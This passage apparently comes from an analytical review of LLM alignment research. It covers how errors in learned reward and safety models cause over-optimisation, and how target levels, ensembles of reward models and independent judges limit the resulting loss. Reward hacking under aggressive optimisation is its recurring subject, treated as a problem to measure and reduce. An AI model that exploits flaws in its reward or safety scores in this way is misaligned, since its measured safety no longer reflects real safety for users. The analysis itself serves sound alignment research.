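A user who asks for a safety level of 0.8 gets a real safety of 0.58. Asking for a higher level raises real safety slightly until measured safety reaches 1.00, but asking for still more lowers real safety. Testing the original model would hardly have revealed the problem, because its measured safety of 0.51 is close to its real safety of 0.49.

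*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* gives an exact formula for the loss. Let *r*\* be the reward that perfectly reflects the user's preferences, *r̃* the learned reward, and 𝒩 = *r̃* − *r*\* its error. For a given prompt, aligning to *r̃* instead of *r*\* lowers the average of *r*\* by

$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left(r^*,\;\frac{e^{r^*/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[e^{r^*/\beta}]}\left(1-\frac{e^{\mathcal N/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[e^{\mathcal N/\beta}]}\right)\right),$$

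where π\* is the policy aligned to *r*\*. The error appears in an exponent and is divided by β, so a one-point error multiplies an answer's relative probability by 2.7 when β is 1 and by 22,000 when β is 0.1. The paper offers this as an explanation for the finding by Gao and colleagues that aggressive alignment to a learned reward leads to reward hacking.

With target levels, the effect of an error in the safety score also depends on the multiplier λ. The error is multiplied by λ in the total score, so the exponent is λ/β times the error. At a λ of 2, the two-point error makes D about 55 times as likely, relative to the other answers, as a correct score would. A higher floor needs a larger λ, so the result depends more on the safety model being right.

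A large error doesn't necessarily make the policy worse, although the paper attributes the loss to the error's size. If 𝒩 is the same for every answer to the prompt, the fraction inside the brackets equals 1 and the loss is zero. Such an error makes an absolute level meaningless but doesn't change the policy at a given λ. The policy gets worse when the error differs between answers, as it does with D's score.

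In 2023, Moskovitz and colleagues proposed holding each reward at the level beyond which it stops being informative. In the example, that is a measured safety of 1.00. A floor at that level would be enough for safety, since the solution with a positive multiplier meets the floor exactly. Helpfulness would need a target too, because maximising a reward gives the developer no level at which to stop. Real safety is only 0.61 even at the best level, so the target limits the damage but does not correct the score.

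To find the level, someone has to measure real quality at several levels, and the answer may change when the other targets change. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves the question of whether thresholds reduce over-optimisation to future research. In that paper, harmlessness levels off at the higher thresholds. This would happen if the score had stopped being informative, but SITAlign chooses among only ten tokens at a time, so it may instead have run out of safer ones.

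### Averaging several reward models

A developer can also try to reduce the error itself by training several reward models and averaging their scores. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* proves that this works under certain assumptions. The *n* reward models must be independent draws from the same training process, their scores must be bounded, and their errors must average to zero on every answer. If all rewards lie between −*B* and *B*, the proof bounds the expected gap in *r*\* between aligning to the average and aligning to *r*\* itself by

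$$\frac{e^{2B/\beta}}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{sd}(r^*)\,\sigma}{\sqrt n},$$

where sd(*r*\*) is the standard deviation of the true reward under the reference model and σ is the root-mean-square error of a single reward model. Halving the bound takes four times as many models.

The bound is useful only when β is fairly large. With *B* and β at 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 and an error of 0.1, 14 models bring the bound down to 0.1. With β at 0.1, the same guarantee would take about 6 × 10¹⁸ models. The actual gap is probably far smaller, because the proof assumes the largest possible weights, but a developer can't use the theorem to decide how many models to train.

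The most doubtful assumption is that errors average to zero. If only one of four safety models gives D a score of 2 and the others correctly give it 0, D's average score is 0.5. A floor of 0.8 then yields a real safety of almost 0.80, up from 0.58. But if all four have learned from similar data that warnings make an answer safe, they all give D a score of 2, and averaging changes nothing. The paper acknowledges that it doesn't cover systematic errors.

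Averaging several reward models doesn't remove every error. If the training data contain no comparisons between refusals and other answers, nothing makes the errors in the reward gap between them average to zero, however many models the developer trains. Averaging doesn't establish a zero point either. Each model's rewards may be shifted by a different amount for each prompt, and the average of those shifts is also arbitrary, so the developer still has to use a margin or judge single answers.

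The paper's experiments don't include ensembles. It cites earlier work as evidence that they help in practice, including a study by Coste and colleagues, who found that ensembles reduce reward hacking. It also cites Eisenstein and colleagues, who say in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" it.

### When judges disagree

To check for over-optimisation, developers need a measure other than the scores they optimised, but two measures may give different results. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, for example, the scores from the dedicated reward and cost models changed with λ in best-of-20, but GPT-4o-mini's ratings on a ten-point scale hardly changed.

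The paper attributes the difference to how each judge relates the two qualities. Across all methods and values of λ, the correlation between helpfulness and harmlessness was 0.73 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.13 for the dedicated models. The paper concludes that GPT-4o-mini merges the two into a general impression of quality. Because changing λ trades one for the other, that impression would stay about the same. The paper therefore recommends the dedicated models for checking whether a constraint holds.

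Alternatively, LARA may have improved its own scores more than it improved the answers. LARA's cost model was trained on BeaverTails, and the dedicated judges come from the PKU-Alignment project, some of whose members helped create BeaverTails. The paper doesn't report what data the judges were trained on. If the data were similar, the judges may overrate the same answers as LARA's cost model, and their agreement with it would be weak evidence that the answers improved.

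The correlations don't show which of the two explanations is right. A correlation of 0.73 means that GPT-4o-mini's helpfulness ratings account for about 53 per cent of the variation in its harmlessness ratings, so the harmlessness ratings could still change substantially with λ. A correlation of 0.13 doesn't show that the dedicated models are accurate, since two sets of random numbers would also be uncorrelated. The judges may also define helpfulness differently. Many BeaverTails prompts invite harmful answers, and a judge that counts instructions for committing a crime as unhelpful will give them low ratings for both helpfulness and harmlessness.

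The results for the three token-level decoders are better evidence, and they count against the paper's explanation. GPT-4o-mini rated the answers from all three as more harmless when λ was higher, and the improvement was consistent for CD-Q. So its ratings can reflect a change in harmlessness when λ changes.

But this doesn't establish that best-of-20 only improved its own scores, because its effect on harmfulness may have been too small to show on a ten-point scale. By LARA's own cost model, raising λ from 0 to 0.6 lowered the average cost of the Llama model's answers by 0.63. If every answer had improved by that amount, annotators would have preferred the new answers to the old on harmlessness about 65 per cent of the time. GPT-4's judgements may have followed the scores so well in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* because that experiment compared answers across the whole range of scores,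 and GPT-4 may be able to tell the extremes apart but still miss small differences.

I think a small real improvement is the most likely explanation, but human judgements would test this better than either set of models. People could label individual answers as safe or unsafe without knowing which λ produced them. Labelling one answer to each of the 1,024 test prompts at two values of λ would usually be enough to detect a rise in the share of safe answers from 85 to 90 per cent.
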